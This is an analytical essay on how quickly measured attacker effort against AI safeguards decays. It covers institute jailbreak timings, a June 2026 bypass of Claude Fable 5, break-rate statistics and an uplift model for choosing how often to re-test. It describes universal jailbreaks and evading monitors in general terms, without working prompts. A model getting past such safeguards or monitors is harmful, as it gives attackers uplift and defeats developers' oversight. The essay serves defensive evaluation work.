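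More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. The AI Security Institute compared several models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute also describes how a more capable model can be easier to attack. If the model understands an unusual language or code that its monitoring program doesn't, an attacker can use it to get requests past the monitor. Upgrading the model while keeping the old monitor could create this gap.

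Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't repair the copies that other people run. Users can switch off separate monitoring programs and easily remove the model's trained refusals. The effort that attackers need for those copies can fall as methods improve, but the developer can't raise it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's series of tests

The AI Security Institute recorded a 40-fold difference in effort between tests of two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second. The resulting attacks were similarly effective, with the first model complying with 98% of harmful requests and the second with 89%. The institute cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice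 could have used them.

The increase is real progress for defenders, but part of it reflects what attackers already knew. The first test took only 10 minutes because the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, while the second took seven hours because the expert had to develop a new and more complex attack. If somebody had published the second attack and the developer had not fixed the weakness, the next tester might also have needed only minutes.

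The attackers also changed. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. If the team was more skilled by the second test, the increase in hours understates how much the safeguards improved. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't separate them.

Differences between systems at about the same date can be nearly as large as the change over six months. The institute reports these comparisons of expert time to a universal jailbreak:

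| Comparison | Less time | More time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Open-weight model against a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort and money companies put into them. Companies have concentrated on biology, which also has fewer harmless uses to protect. The institute found that models sometimes answered a harmful request without any jailbreak, even in a heavily defended category. A single estimate of the effort needed to attack a system is therefore of little use without the domain it applies to.

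By the end of 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and it found them again in its 2026 tests of OpenAI's models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final fix, so the six-hour figure applies only to the safeguards before the update.

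The institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the system in response to each set of findings. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific methods before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

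OpenAI gave these testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the monitor that judges answers, and immediate feedback from the classifiers. An outside attacker without this help would probably need longer, so the result is a cautious estimate of effort. However, stolen or leaked information could give an attacker some of the same advantages.

In the FAR.AI tests, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after its release and found no universal jailbreak. By contrast, the institute's experts could adapt their attacks and see how the defences responded, and they often needed only hours. AI Frontiers also reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The failure of known methods is therefore weak evidence that an expert who can invent new ones would also fail.

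The institute's figures don't support extrapolating a trend, such as multiplying seven hours by 40 to predict about 280 hours for a model released another six months later. The first two figures are for biology and the later ones for cyber, the systems come from different points in the development of both attacks and defences, and the institute chose the first pair to show that some safeguards had improved a lot.

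The series, like the counts for Grok, also compares successive models and never follows one deployed system over time. Suppose the developer's January model took ten minutes to break and her July model took seven hours. Breaking the January model in July might take five minutes, or ten hours if she had repaired it well. To find out, she would have to attack it again in July. The repeated rounds on GPT-5.6 come closer to this, but they took place before launch and OpenAI was changing the safeguards throughout, so they don't show what happens to a system in public use.

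### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying system with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Because Fable 5 was open to the public, its safeguards had to keep people from using the system's more dangerous abilities.

Anthropic says that in the weeks before launch, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it expected someone to find one eventually.

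By the rule of three, even 3,000 hours of searching without finding a universal jailbreak would be compatible with finding ten in the next 10,000 hours. The evidence was probably weaker, because several organisations working over several weeks are unlikely to have spent all their hours on the same search against the same safeguards.

A different kind of problem emerged within three days. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud providers that sells its models, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon reported this to the US administration on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning.

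On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. At that point, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three days. The company's claim therefore rested mostly on expert testing, with very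 little evidence from public use.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks, and the dispute over severity

Anthropic divides jailbreaks by what they let a user do. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that lies within the safety margin and is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon bypass as minor.

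OpenAI also concentrates on universal jailbreaks, for reasons specific to cyberattacks. Substantial help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, performance suffers and the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially. This is true if one failure ends the project. With a 90% chance of success at each step, an attacker would complete 100 steps without a failure only about once in 38,000 tries. But if the attacker can retry failed steps, completing all 100 takes about 111 attempts on average. The argument for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks therefore depends on bans or other penalties that make each failure a serious setback.

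Anthropic argues that the Amazon bypass was minor because weaker models could produce the same results. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. An attacker with access to these models would have gained little from the bypass. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report.

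The administration saw it differently. Sources told Axios that the report showed how to reach parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. An official said other models didn't raise the same concern because they did not reach Mythos's level. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

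Anthropic has the better evidence about what the researchers obtained. It named the models it tested, and the officials whom Axios quotes don't dispute that weaker models could do the same. Still, Anthropic had a strong interest in the answer, and Moussouris received the report from Anthropic. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities, while its account of 30 June added the exploit code. The comparison with weaker models shows that the answers in the report were available elsewhere, but it can't rule out the government's underlying worry that a method that gets harmless answers past a classifier might, with more work, get dangerous ones past it too. Anthropic says the technique revealed no abilities unique to Mythos, which is evidence about the attacks people had tried by then.

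The dispute arose partly because companies and governments had no shared scale for severity. Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it.

The resulting draft scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has since released the first version of a common framework, Kumari reports in *Explained*.

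Scores on these criteria can change while the jailbreak stays the same. Once somebody posts a secret method, it becomes easy to obtain, which could raise its score immediately. The advantage over existing tools may shrink as weaker or freely available models catch up. Severity scores therefore need dates, as effort estimates do.

A change in the developer's rules can also change what counts as a jailbreak. Fable 5.1 lets users search for software vulnerabilities, though Anthropic still blocks them from developing exploits. Much of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would now be permitted. A red team that repeated their work on the new version might report fewer successful attacks, even if its members were just as skilled and got the same answers.

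## Conservative estimates for the time between evaluations

A developer who tested her safeguards in January may still be relying on the result in May. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, calls this problem evidence decay. A claim that was sound at release can become outdated even though the system never fails a release-time test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a different kind of claim, that a model is unable to work secretly against its developer. It advises reviewers to ask how long such a claim stays valid and why, and what observation would invalidate it.

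To answer that for safeguards, the developer needs a rule for what to assume as the evaluation result gets older. The table applies five rules, from least to most cautious, to the made-up round, in which ten testers had three successes in 353 hours.

| Rule | Mean effort the day after the round | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the result forward | 118 hours | 118 hours | 118 hours |
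| Use its lower confidence bound | 45 hours | 45 hours | 45 hours |
| Halve that bound every three months | 45 hours | 23 hours | 11 hours |
| Allow for a sudden break, at one a year | 45 hours | 45 hours, with a 22% chance of minutes | 45 hours, with a 39% chance of minutes |
| Assume the safeguards fail the day after the test | minutes | minutes | minutes |

The 118-hour result is a best estimate, and the true mean is roughly as likely to be lower as higher, so carrying the result forward isn't cautious even on the first day. Doing so also assumes that attackers learn nothing in six months.

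The lower confidence bound of 45 hours allows for chance variation in a small sample, but the 95% confidence applies only to January. The bound may still hold after some later decline, although it wasn't calculated to allow for one. If the true mean was 118 hours in January and halved every three months, it would take about four months to fall below 45. If the true mean was already close to 45, it could fall below the bound within days.

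The third rule assumes that effort declines over time. If effort has a half-life of h months, the bound after t months is 45 × 2^(−t/h) hours, which gives 11 hours after six months when h is three. Assuming a constant success rate, 29% of attackers as good as the testers would succeed within 40 hours if the mean were 118 hours, 58% if it were 45 hours, and 97% if it were 11 hours. The bound depends mostly on the half-life. After six months it is 32 hours with a half-life of one year, and about 43 minutes with a half-life of one month.

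A steady decline doesn't describe the sudden drop after somebody posts a working universal jailbreak. The fourth rule therefore keeps the measured bound but adds a probability that it no longer applies. (A developer who expects both kinds of change can combine the third and fourth rules.)

The fifth rule never overstates attacker effort. Clymer and colleagues use a version of it as a check alongside their main estimate. Their safety case has to bound the risk over the next month or more in the worst case, where the safeguards suddenly stop working entirely. Meeting this requirement doesn't always mean closing the system, because an attacker may still need months to do serious harm with an unguarded model.

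### Many hours or a few minutes

Let b be the break rate, the expected number of times per year that a deployed safeguard falls to a universal jailbreak. Divide a period of t years into n short pieces. If breaks are equally likely at any time and independent of one another, the chance of a break in one piece is about bt/n, and the chance of none in all n pieces is (1 − bt/n)^n. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−bt), so the chance of at least one break is

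1 − e^(−bt).

At an average of one break a year, the chance of at least one break is 8% in the first month, 22% in three months, 39% in six months and 63% in a year. The chance after a year is below 100% because some years have no breaks and others have several. The formula gives the chance that a break has happened at some point. If the developer can notice and repair breaks, the chance that the safeguards are down on a particular day is lower.

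After six months, there is a 61% chance that an attack still takes 45 hours of effort and a 39% chance that it takes, for example, six minutes. The average is about 28 hours, which is misleading because an attacker would face either the 45-hour task or the six-minute one.

Using the average also underestimates the risk. An attacker willing to spend one hour will almost certainly succeed if there has been a break, because an hour is enough to copy a published method. If there hasn't been a break, the chance is about 2%, because an hour is rarely enough to find a new method. The overall chance is 41%, whereas an estimate based on the 28-hour mean would be about 4%.

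Attackers also tend to succeed or fail together. If 1,000 people each spend an hour, the expected number of successes is about 400, but the actual number is very unlikely to be close to that. About 22 will succeed if there has been no break, and nearly all will if there has been one. A developer who needs a single number should therefore calculate the risk separately for each case and then average the risks. She would learn more from two figures, the effort required if the safeguards are intact and the chance that they aren't, than from any single estimate of hours.

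The formula assumes that the break rate stays constant, which may be wrong. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) examines how the chance that attackers exploit a known vulnerability in ordinary software changes as the vulnerability ages. It measures the time from publication to listing for 1,362 entries in a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which allows the rate to rise or fall with age, and finds that the rate falls. If breaks of AI safeguards followed the same pattern after release, with the same 63% chance in the first year, the chance of a break would be about 20% in the first month instead of 8%, and 48% in the first six months instead of 39%.

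It isn't clear that safeguards follow this pattern. A launch attracts attention, which would lead to earlier breaks, but the successes in Anthropic's public demonstration came late. The catalogue is also biased, because it reflects federal priorities and may list a vulnerability long after the first attack.

### Where the rates could come from

The cleanest way to measure how fast attacker effort declines is to test an unchanged system twice. Suppose the developer keeps a copy of the January system and, in July, gives ten equally skilled testers 40 hours each to attack it using any method known by then. Six succeed, and the ten testers spend a total of 320 hours. Estimated effort has fallen from 118 hours to 53, which implies a half-life of about five months.

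With only nine successes across the two rounds, though, an approximate 90% range for the half-life runs from about two months to no decline at all. A second round of the same size would therefore do little to justify the three months in the table. The results would also apply to a frozen copy, not to the deployed system, which is repaired and updated.

There is even less public data. Neither the UK AI Security Institute's comparisons nor Anthropic's bounties tested the same deployed safeguards at two dates, so neither gives a clean measurement of a half-life. The three-month figure is an assumption, and a developer who uses it should label it as one.

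Past breaks can also be used to estimate b, the rate of breaks. If a developer's safeguards broke twice in two years, the best estimate of b is one a year. But two breaks are consistent with a rate of about 0.2 to 3.1 a year (a 90% range), which puts the chance of a break in the next six months between 9% and 79%. If there were no breaks in one year, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of three a year, or a 78% chance of a break in six months. To show with 95% confidence that b is no more than one a year, the developer would need three years without a break, which is probably longer than they would leave a system unchanged.

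She also has to decide which events count. The June bypass of Claude Fable 5, for instance, might count as a break on the government's view of its severity but not on Anthropic's. Some breaks also go unnoticed. Shaffer and Voicu explain that a security control that stops 70% of attacks and doesn't detect the other 30% will look almost perfect in its own logs. If a developer learns of only half the universal jailbreaks that attackers find, the true rate is twice the one she counts, and the six-month chance rises from 39% to 63%.

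Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, studied how much a record without failures can prove. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

So a system that has survived six months has an even chance of surviving another six, and one that has survived one month has a one-in-seven chance of surviving the next six.

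Littlewood and Strigini apply similar reasoning to a method that has worked on every past project. After n successes in n independent trials, again starting from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If each trial is a six-month interval and success means no break, four successful intervals give 83%. Reaching 95% takes 18 intervals, or nine years. They consider such assumptions probably optimistic, because a new project may differ from the old ones in ways nobody has measured. A new interval may also differ from earlier ones in such ways, since attackers may have tools they didn't have before.

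### Using expert judgement

Because the records are so short, expert opinion will have a large influence on any estimate. Experts may find it easier to give the chance of a break next month than a yearly rate. Shaffer and Voicu convert such probabilities to rates with a standard formula, in which a probability P over a time t implies a rate of −ln(1 − P)/t. A 10% chance in one month therefore implies about 1.3 breaks a year, or a 47% chance of at least one break in six months. Multiplying 10% by the number of months would give 60% for six months and an impossible 120% for a year.

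Shaffer and Voicu estimate how well security controls work by asking each expert for a middle estimate and an upper one, to capture the expert's uncertainty. They combine the answers, take the lowest of several averages as the cautious figure, and update it with test results. They give more weight to experts who rate their own expertise highly, and admit that this arithmetic isn't valid but use it as a practical compromise. A developer could collect estimates of break rates in much the same way, but the cautious choice would be the highest average.

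The more strongly the experts hold their view, the less new evidence changes the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula allows for this. Suppose two panels both expect one break a year, but the first treats its opinion as worth one year of data and the second as worth ten. Before deployment, the first panel's estimated chance of a break in the next six months is 33%, and the second's is 39%. After six months without a break, their estimates for the following six months are 25% and 37%.

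Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considers a set of starting beliefs instead of one exact opinion, and finds the belief that gives the worst forecast of future operation without failure. In a simple case of our own, the experts might agree only that they are 90% sure the break rate is at most one a year. The worst belief consistent with this gives a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one a year and a 10% chance that it is so high that a break is practically certain. The chance of a break in six months is then 0.9 × 39% + 10%, or about 45%. This is only slightly higher than the 39% for a rate of exactly one a year, but it explicitly includes the experts' remaining doubt. The calculation offers no protection if the experts are wrong to be 90% sure.

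### What software reliability models can predict

Engineers have tried for decades to forecast failures in ordinary software. A software reliability growth model uses the times of past failures to estimate how long a program will run before it fails again, assuming that programmers fix each fault after it causes a failure. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) reports that more than a hundred such models exist and discusses the difficulty of applying them to software that changes daily or weekly.

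Littlewood and Strigini found that these models could often make accurate predictions if the future resembled the past. No single model was reliable for every program, and nobody could tell in advance which would suit a given one. Their solution was to run several models on the program's failure data and see which had predicted well.

They also found diminishing returns in data from one command and control system. The total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often. A developer who repairs jailbreaks may see the same pattern, with large increases in attacker effort at first and smaller ones later.

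Growth models fit the third rule poorly, though, because they describe software getting better, while the developer worries about safeguards getting worse. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) warns that the models may give unreasonable results when the data show no growth. Successful prediction also depends mainly on the conditions of use staying the same, and an attacker who invents a new technique changes them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models assume perfect repairs or average out short setbacks, even though a bad repair could in principle make a system worse by any amount.

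Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, took a different approach, on the grounds that ordinary growth models work in the short term but not over much longer periods. They calculated a worst case instead of extending a trend. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ, and programmers remove it the first time it does. Its chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is then λe^(−λt). A fault with a high rate has probably gone by time t, and one with a low rate contributes little, so the worst fault lies in between, at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et). If the program started with N faults, its failure rate is at most

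N/(et),

where e is about 2.718.

Suppose the system in the made-up round began with 20 weaknesses and the developer repaired each one as soon as a tester found it. After 353 hours, the mean effort for the next success would be at least 353 × 2.718/20, or about 48 hours. With 100 weaknesses, this lower bound would be less than 10 hours. The formula doesn't require a trend in the data, but it requires the initial number of weaknesses, which is unknown for safeguards because it includes ones that depend on attacks nobody has invented.

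Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with records from several systems. In an experiment with stable test inputs, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound, and the one that fell far short came from a fault that a repair had introduced. For a telephone switch, the mean time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the bound, but some later results were close to the bound or worse, apparently because customers installed the switch at new sites and used it in new ways. A worst-case formula that is far too pessimistic while use stays the same can therefore be too optimistic when use changes, which is when an AI developer most needs it.

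### What vulnerability discovery models can predict

Vulnerability discovery models are a closer parallel, because they forecast how many security holes people will find in a program after its release. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, tested eight of them on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. They fitted each curve to the first months after a release and then checked it against later months. Earlier studies had mostly fitted a curve to a program's whole history, which shows only that the curve can describe the past.

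They rejected two of the models outright. For releases less than a year old, a straight line did best, and they recommend it for predicting the next three to six months. For older releases, S-shaped curves did better. No model was good enough at predicting 24 months ahead.

A straight line means that people find holes at a constant rate, so this result modestly supports using a constant break rate over a six-month interval. However, a model passed if it scored above 0.5, with a good fit counted as 1, an inconclusive result as 0.5 and a failure as 0. A model whose every prediction was inconclusive would have scored exactly 0.5, so passing is weak evidence of accuracy.

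Nguyen and Massacci also needed far more data than a developer gets from periodic rounds. They used monthly counts and waited until a release was six months old before fitting a curve. With a round every six months, a developer would need two and a half years to collect six results. They also insisted on treating each release separately, since a new version of Firefox could differ from the previous one in 30% or more of its code. When they combined two versions, the total showed a trend that neither version had. A series of tests on successive AI models could mislead a developer in the same way.

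*An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012), an earlier study by Nguyen and Massacci, suggests that methods for ordinary faults don't transfer easily to security. One of the models it rejected, by the security researcher Ross Anderson, came from reliability growth theory. Nguyen and Massacci concluded from its failure that people discover vulnerabilities differently from normal bugs because they are more interested in looking for them. The effort put into the search therefore matters as much as the number of vulnerabilities, and a forecast in calendar time has to make assumptions about both.

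New tools can make even a short-term forecast wrong. Shaffer and Voicu report that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted about 59,400 published software vulnerabilities for 2026, with an upper limit of nearly 118,000. By the end of April, the count was 46.3% above the forecast for those months. FIRST attributed the rise mainly to AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and to an expansion of the programme that registers vulnerabilities. It raised its forecast for the year to about 65,600, which is well within the original range, so that range may still turn out to be right.

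### The objection from excessive caution

In the made-up round, moving from 118 hours to the confidence bound of 45 cuts the estimate by a factor of 2.6, and the assumed decline cuts it by another factor of 4, to about 11 hours. If the testers were also twice as fast as real attackers, and instant feedback on their answers doubled their speed again, a real attacker in January would have needed about 470 hours. The developer would be planning for less than a fortieth of that. She might close a system that was safe enough, or tighten its classifiers and block researchers with legitimate questions. If this happened after every round, her colleagues would have good reason to stop taking the warnings seriously.

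Clymer and colleagues concede the point and leave developing reliable but less conservative evaluations to future work. The objection is strongest against the third and fifth rules, because once the developer divides a 95% confidence bound by an invented rate of decline, the result no longer has a known confidence level.

One reply is to state each margin separately. Clymer and colleagues do this for several of their choices, describing the alternatives and what each would require. For example, they assume a novice can benefit from a fixed number of answers per day and choose an upper limit for that number. A developer could use a lower limit for some stages of the attacker's project, but would first have to study those stages in more detail. Anyone who thinks the total is too cautious can then dispute a particular assumption. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*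 (2025) quotes a company that may test more often if progress suggests its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". Outsiders can't check that judgement unless the company publishes the size of the buffer.

Keeping the margins separate also lets the developer combine them properly. Multiplying 2.6 by 4 assumes both that she was unlucky in the sample and that the decline was as bad as she feared. Suppose each margin on its own would be too small one time in 20, the two errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A combined margin of about 5.4, instead of 10.3, would then be too small one time in 20, which gives 22 hours instead of 11. This estimate is much less restrictive, but it is reliable only if a decline of fourfold or more in six months is a one in 20 event.

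A developer can also make a bound less conservative by adding measurements or assumptions. This reduces false alarms but gives less protection if the developer is wrong about the system. Bishop and Bloomfield made their bound three to five times less pessimistic in the long run by adding a measurement of the initial failure rate. For the telephone switch, the revised predictions were accurate to within a factor of three, but Bishop and Bloomfield warn that the original bound fails less often when patterns of use change. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they developed another less pessimistic bound by assuming more about how failure rates vary between faults.

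A developer can also check old estimates against the next round of evaluation. Suppose that in January she records a forecast that the mean attacker effort in July will be at least 11 hours. In July, before making any repairs, she has a similar team attack the deployed system. If the attacks take 53 hours on average, the forecast was conservative, and a run of such results would justify a smaller margin.

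The check is fair but slow, because a bound that fails one time in five would still survive five rounds in a row about a third of the time. To distinguish it from a bound that almost never fails, she would need about 14 successful rounds, or seven years. She could learn faster by pooling results from several systems, though a new attack that breaks them all at once would count as only one piece of evidence. She also has to record any jailbreaks reported between rounds, because a March break that she repaired in April may not show up in the July result.

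## How long an evaluation interval can safely be

Estimates of attacker effort get less reliable as they age, so a developer has to decide how long to wait before testing again. The safe interval depends on how quickly attackers can cause harm once they break a safeguard. A break that goes unnoticed for a month may do little damage if attackers need a year of work even with an unguarded model, but a month is far too long if they need only a weekend.

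The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues provides a way to calculate how long an evaluation interval can safely be. The motivation, according to the AI Security Institute, is that a company can set a threshold for how well its safeguards must perform only if it knows what level of risk that performance corresponds to.

### From attacker effort to expected damage

The model compares three situations. In A_none nobody has access to the AI assistant, in A_pre people have it without safeguards, and in A_post they have it with safeguards. The other symbols are:

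- T is the time an attacker invests in an attempt to cause large-scale harm, and f_T(t) is its probability density.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances that an attempt lasting time t succeeds in each of the three situations.
- r is a number of harmful requests, Q is a novice's daily number with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the time lost to evading safeguards for r requests.

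Experts on the threat estimate T, a, D and p_none. They use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q, and E(r) comes from the evasion cost curves. The uplift U is the yearly damage that the guarded assistant adds:

U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)  (1)

R(A_none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt  (2)

R(A_post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt  (3)

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)  (4)

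The integrals run from zero to infinity and average the chance of success over all the amounts of time attackers might spend. Equation 4 shifts the unguarded curve to the right by the time attackers lose to safeguards.

Equation 2 is corrected here. The published version has p_pre where p_none should be, almost certainly by mistake, since the paper defines p_none but never uses it in an equation. The correction also fits the usual meaning of uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

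In a made-up example, attackers make ten attempts a year and each success causes $100 million in damage. Finding a universal jailbreak takes 30 days, after which every request goes through. An attacker with 100 days therefore has 70 days with an unguarded model, which gives a 14% chance of success.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
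|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 50 days | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 days | 20% | 2% | 20% | 14% |
| Average | | 0.7% | 8% | 3.4% |

Expected damage is $7 million a year without AI, $80 million with the unguarded model and $34 million with the guarded one. The guarded assistant therefore adds $27 million a year, compared with $73 million if it had no safeguards. Equation 2 as published would give an uplift of 34 − 80, or minus $46 million, which would wrongly imply that releasing the assistant reduces expected damage.

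A subtler problem is that equation 4 treats E(r) as a single number, although Clymer and colleagues define it as a random variable because some people evade safeguards much faster than others. Suppose half the attackers find a jailbreak immediately and the other half need 60 days. The mean is still 30 days, so equation 4 still gives attackers with 50 days a 2% chance of success. But the faster half have all 50 days left and a 10% chance, while the others run out of time, so the average is 5%. A developer should calculate the chance of success for each possible evasion time and average the results.

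The equation can also make the guarded assistant look safer than no assistant. If evasion took 100 days, no attacker in the example would have any time left, and the uplift would be minus $7 million. But an attacker who couldn't get past the safeguards could ignore the assistant and work as before. Using the higher of p_post and p_none would fix this.

The model also assumes that attackers make a fixed number of attempts a year, spread evenly over time, and that the attempts are independent. Both assumptions could fail if one success encourages imitators. The developer can allow for this by choosing a higher value of a, but this will cause more false alarms.

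### A sudden universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues use the model to simulate what happens if safeguards suddenly stop working. Each run draws random starting dates for the attackers' projects, and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen date. From then on, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who have already started keep their progress and continue at the unguarded speed.

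Suppose evading safeguards doubles the time an attacker needs for every task. After 40 days she has made as much progress as she would have made in 20 days with an unguarded model, and in the example above her chance of success is 2%. If a universal jailbreak appears on day 40, she needs only 30 more days to reach the 10% chance that an attacker with an unguarded model reaches on day 50, so she gets there on day 70 instead of day 100.

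In the published simulation, the yearly rate of expected damage starts to climb when the jailbreak appears, passes the developer's limit three months later, and eventually levels off. The delay occurs because attackers still have weeks or months of work to do. The hypothetical developer can respond in one month, so she can act before the risk passes the limit.

The three-month delay depends on parameters that Clymer and colleagues chose as an example, and they call their simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A stricter limit on risk or a rush of new attackers would shorten the delay. The simulation excludes such a rush by assuming that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts.

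The paper's pseudo-code, however, appears to count some of the risk twice. To calculate an attacker's chance of success after the jailbreak, it adds the chance she had built up beforehand to a total that already includes it. If the program that produced the chart does the same, the chart overstates the risk, and the correct delay would be longer than three months.

### The longest interval

Clymer and colleagues don't calculate a longest safe interval, because their developer tests continuously, but their simulation implies one. In the worst case, the safeguards break the day after a round ends. The developer notices at the next round, one interval later, and then needs her response time to act. If the interval is τ, the response time is g, and the risk takes a time M to pass the limit, she is safe only if

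τ + g ≤ M.

With M at three months and g at one month, the longest interval is two months. This assumes that every round detects any break that has already occurred. If a round lasts three weeks and somebody posts a jailbreak on its second day, the testers might not discover it until the end of the next round. Allowing for this delay would cut the interval to about 40 days.

The hypothetical developer, who tests every six months, would often miss the deadline. If the safeguards break in the first four months after a round, they will stay broken for at least three months. At an average of one break a year, the chance of this is 28% in any six-month interval and 49% over a year.

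A faster response allows a longer interval. For example, a company that needs two weeks for repairs could test every two and a half months, while one that can close access within a day could wait almost three months. Anthropic took about a day to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 but about two weeks to train a new classifier. A company that plans to rely on closing access must be willing to cut off all its legitimate users, possibly for a false alarm. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release, like a fire drill, so that the planned time is realistic.

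### How much of the time a break goes unnoticed

The interval condition concerns the worst case. A developer may also want to know how much of the time, on average, her safeguards are broken without her knowledge. If b is the break rate per year and the last round found no break, the chance that the safeguards are broken after a time t is 1 − e^(−bt). Averaging this over the whole interval τ gives

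1 − (1 − e^(−bτ))/(bτ).

When bτ is small, this is close to bτ/2, because a break then happens, on average, halfway through the interval. The table uses a best estimate of one break a year and a range of 0.2 to 3.1 breaks a year, which two breaks in two years would support.

| Interval | 0.2 breaks a year | 1 break a year | 3.1 breaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| One month | 0.8% | 4% | 12% |
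| Two months | 1.6% | 8% | 22% |
| Three months | 2.5% | 12% | 30% |
| Six months | 5% | 21% | 49% |
| One year | 9% | 37% | 69% |

Uncertainty about the break rate matters as much as the choice of interval. A developer who tests every six months and faces 0.2 breaks a year does slightly better than one who tests every two months and faces one break a year.

The formula comes from safety engineering. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant may sit idle for years, and it can rust open without anyone noticing until it is needed. Engineers therefore run proof tests, operating the valve to check that it works. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, take the probability that such a device has failed by time t and average it over the interval between proof tests. They interpret the result both as the average probability that the device can't respond when needed and as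 the average fraction of time it is out of action. PTC's *Lambda-Tau Calculations*, a help page for engineering software, gives the short form λτ/2, where λ is the failure rate.

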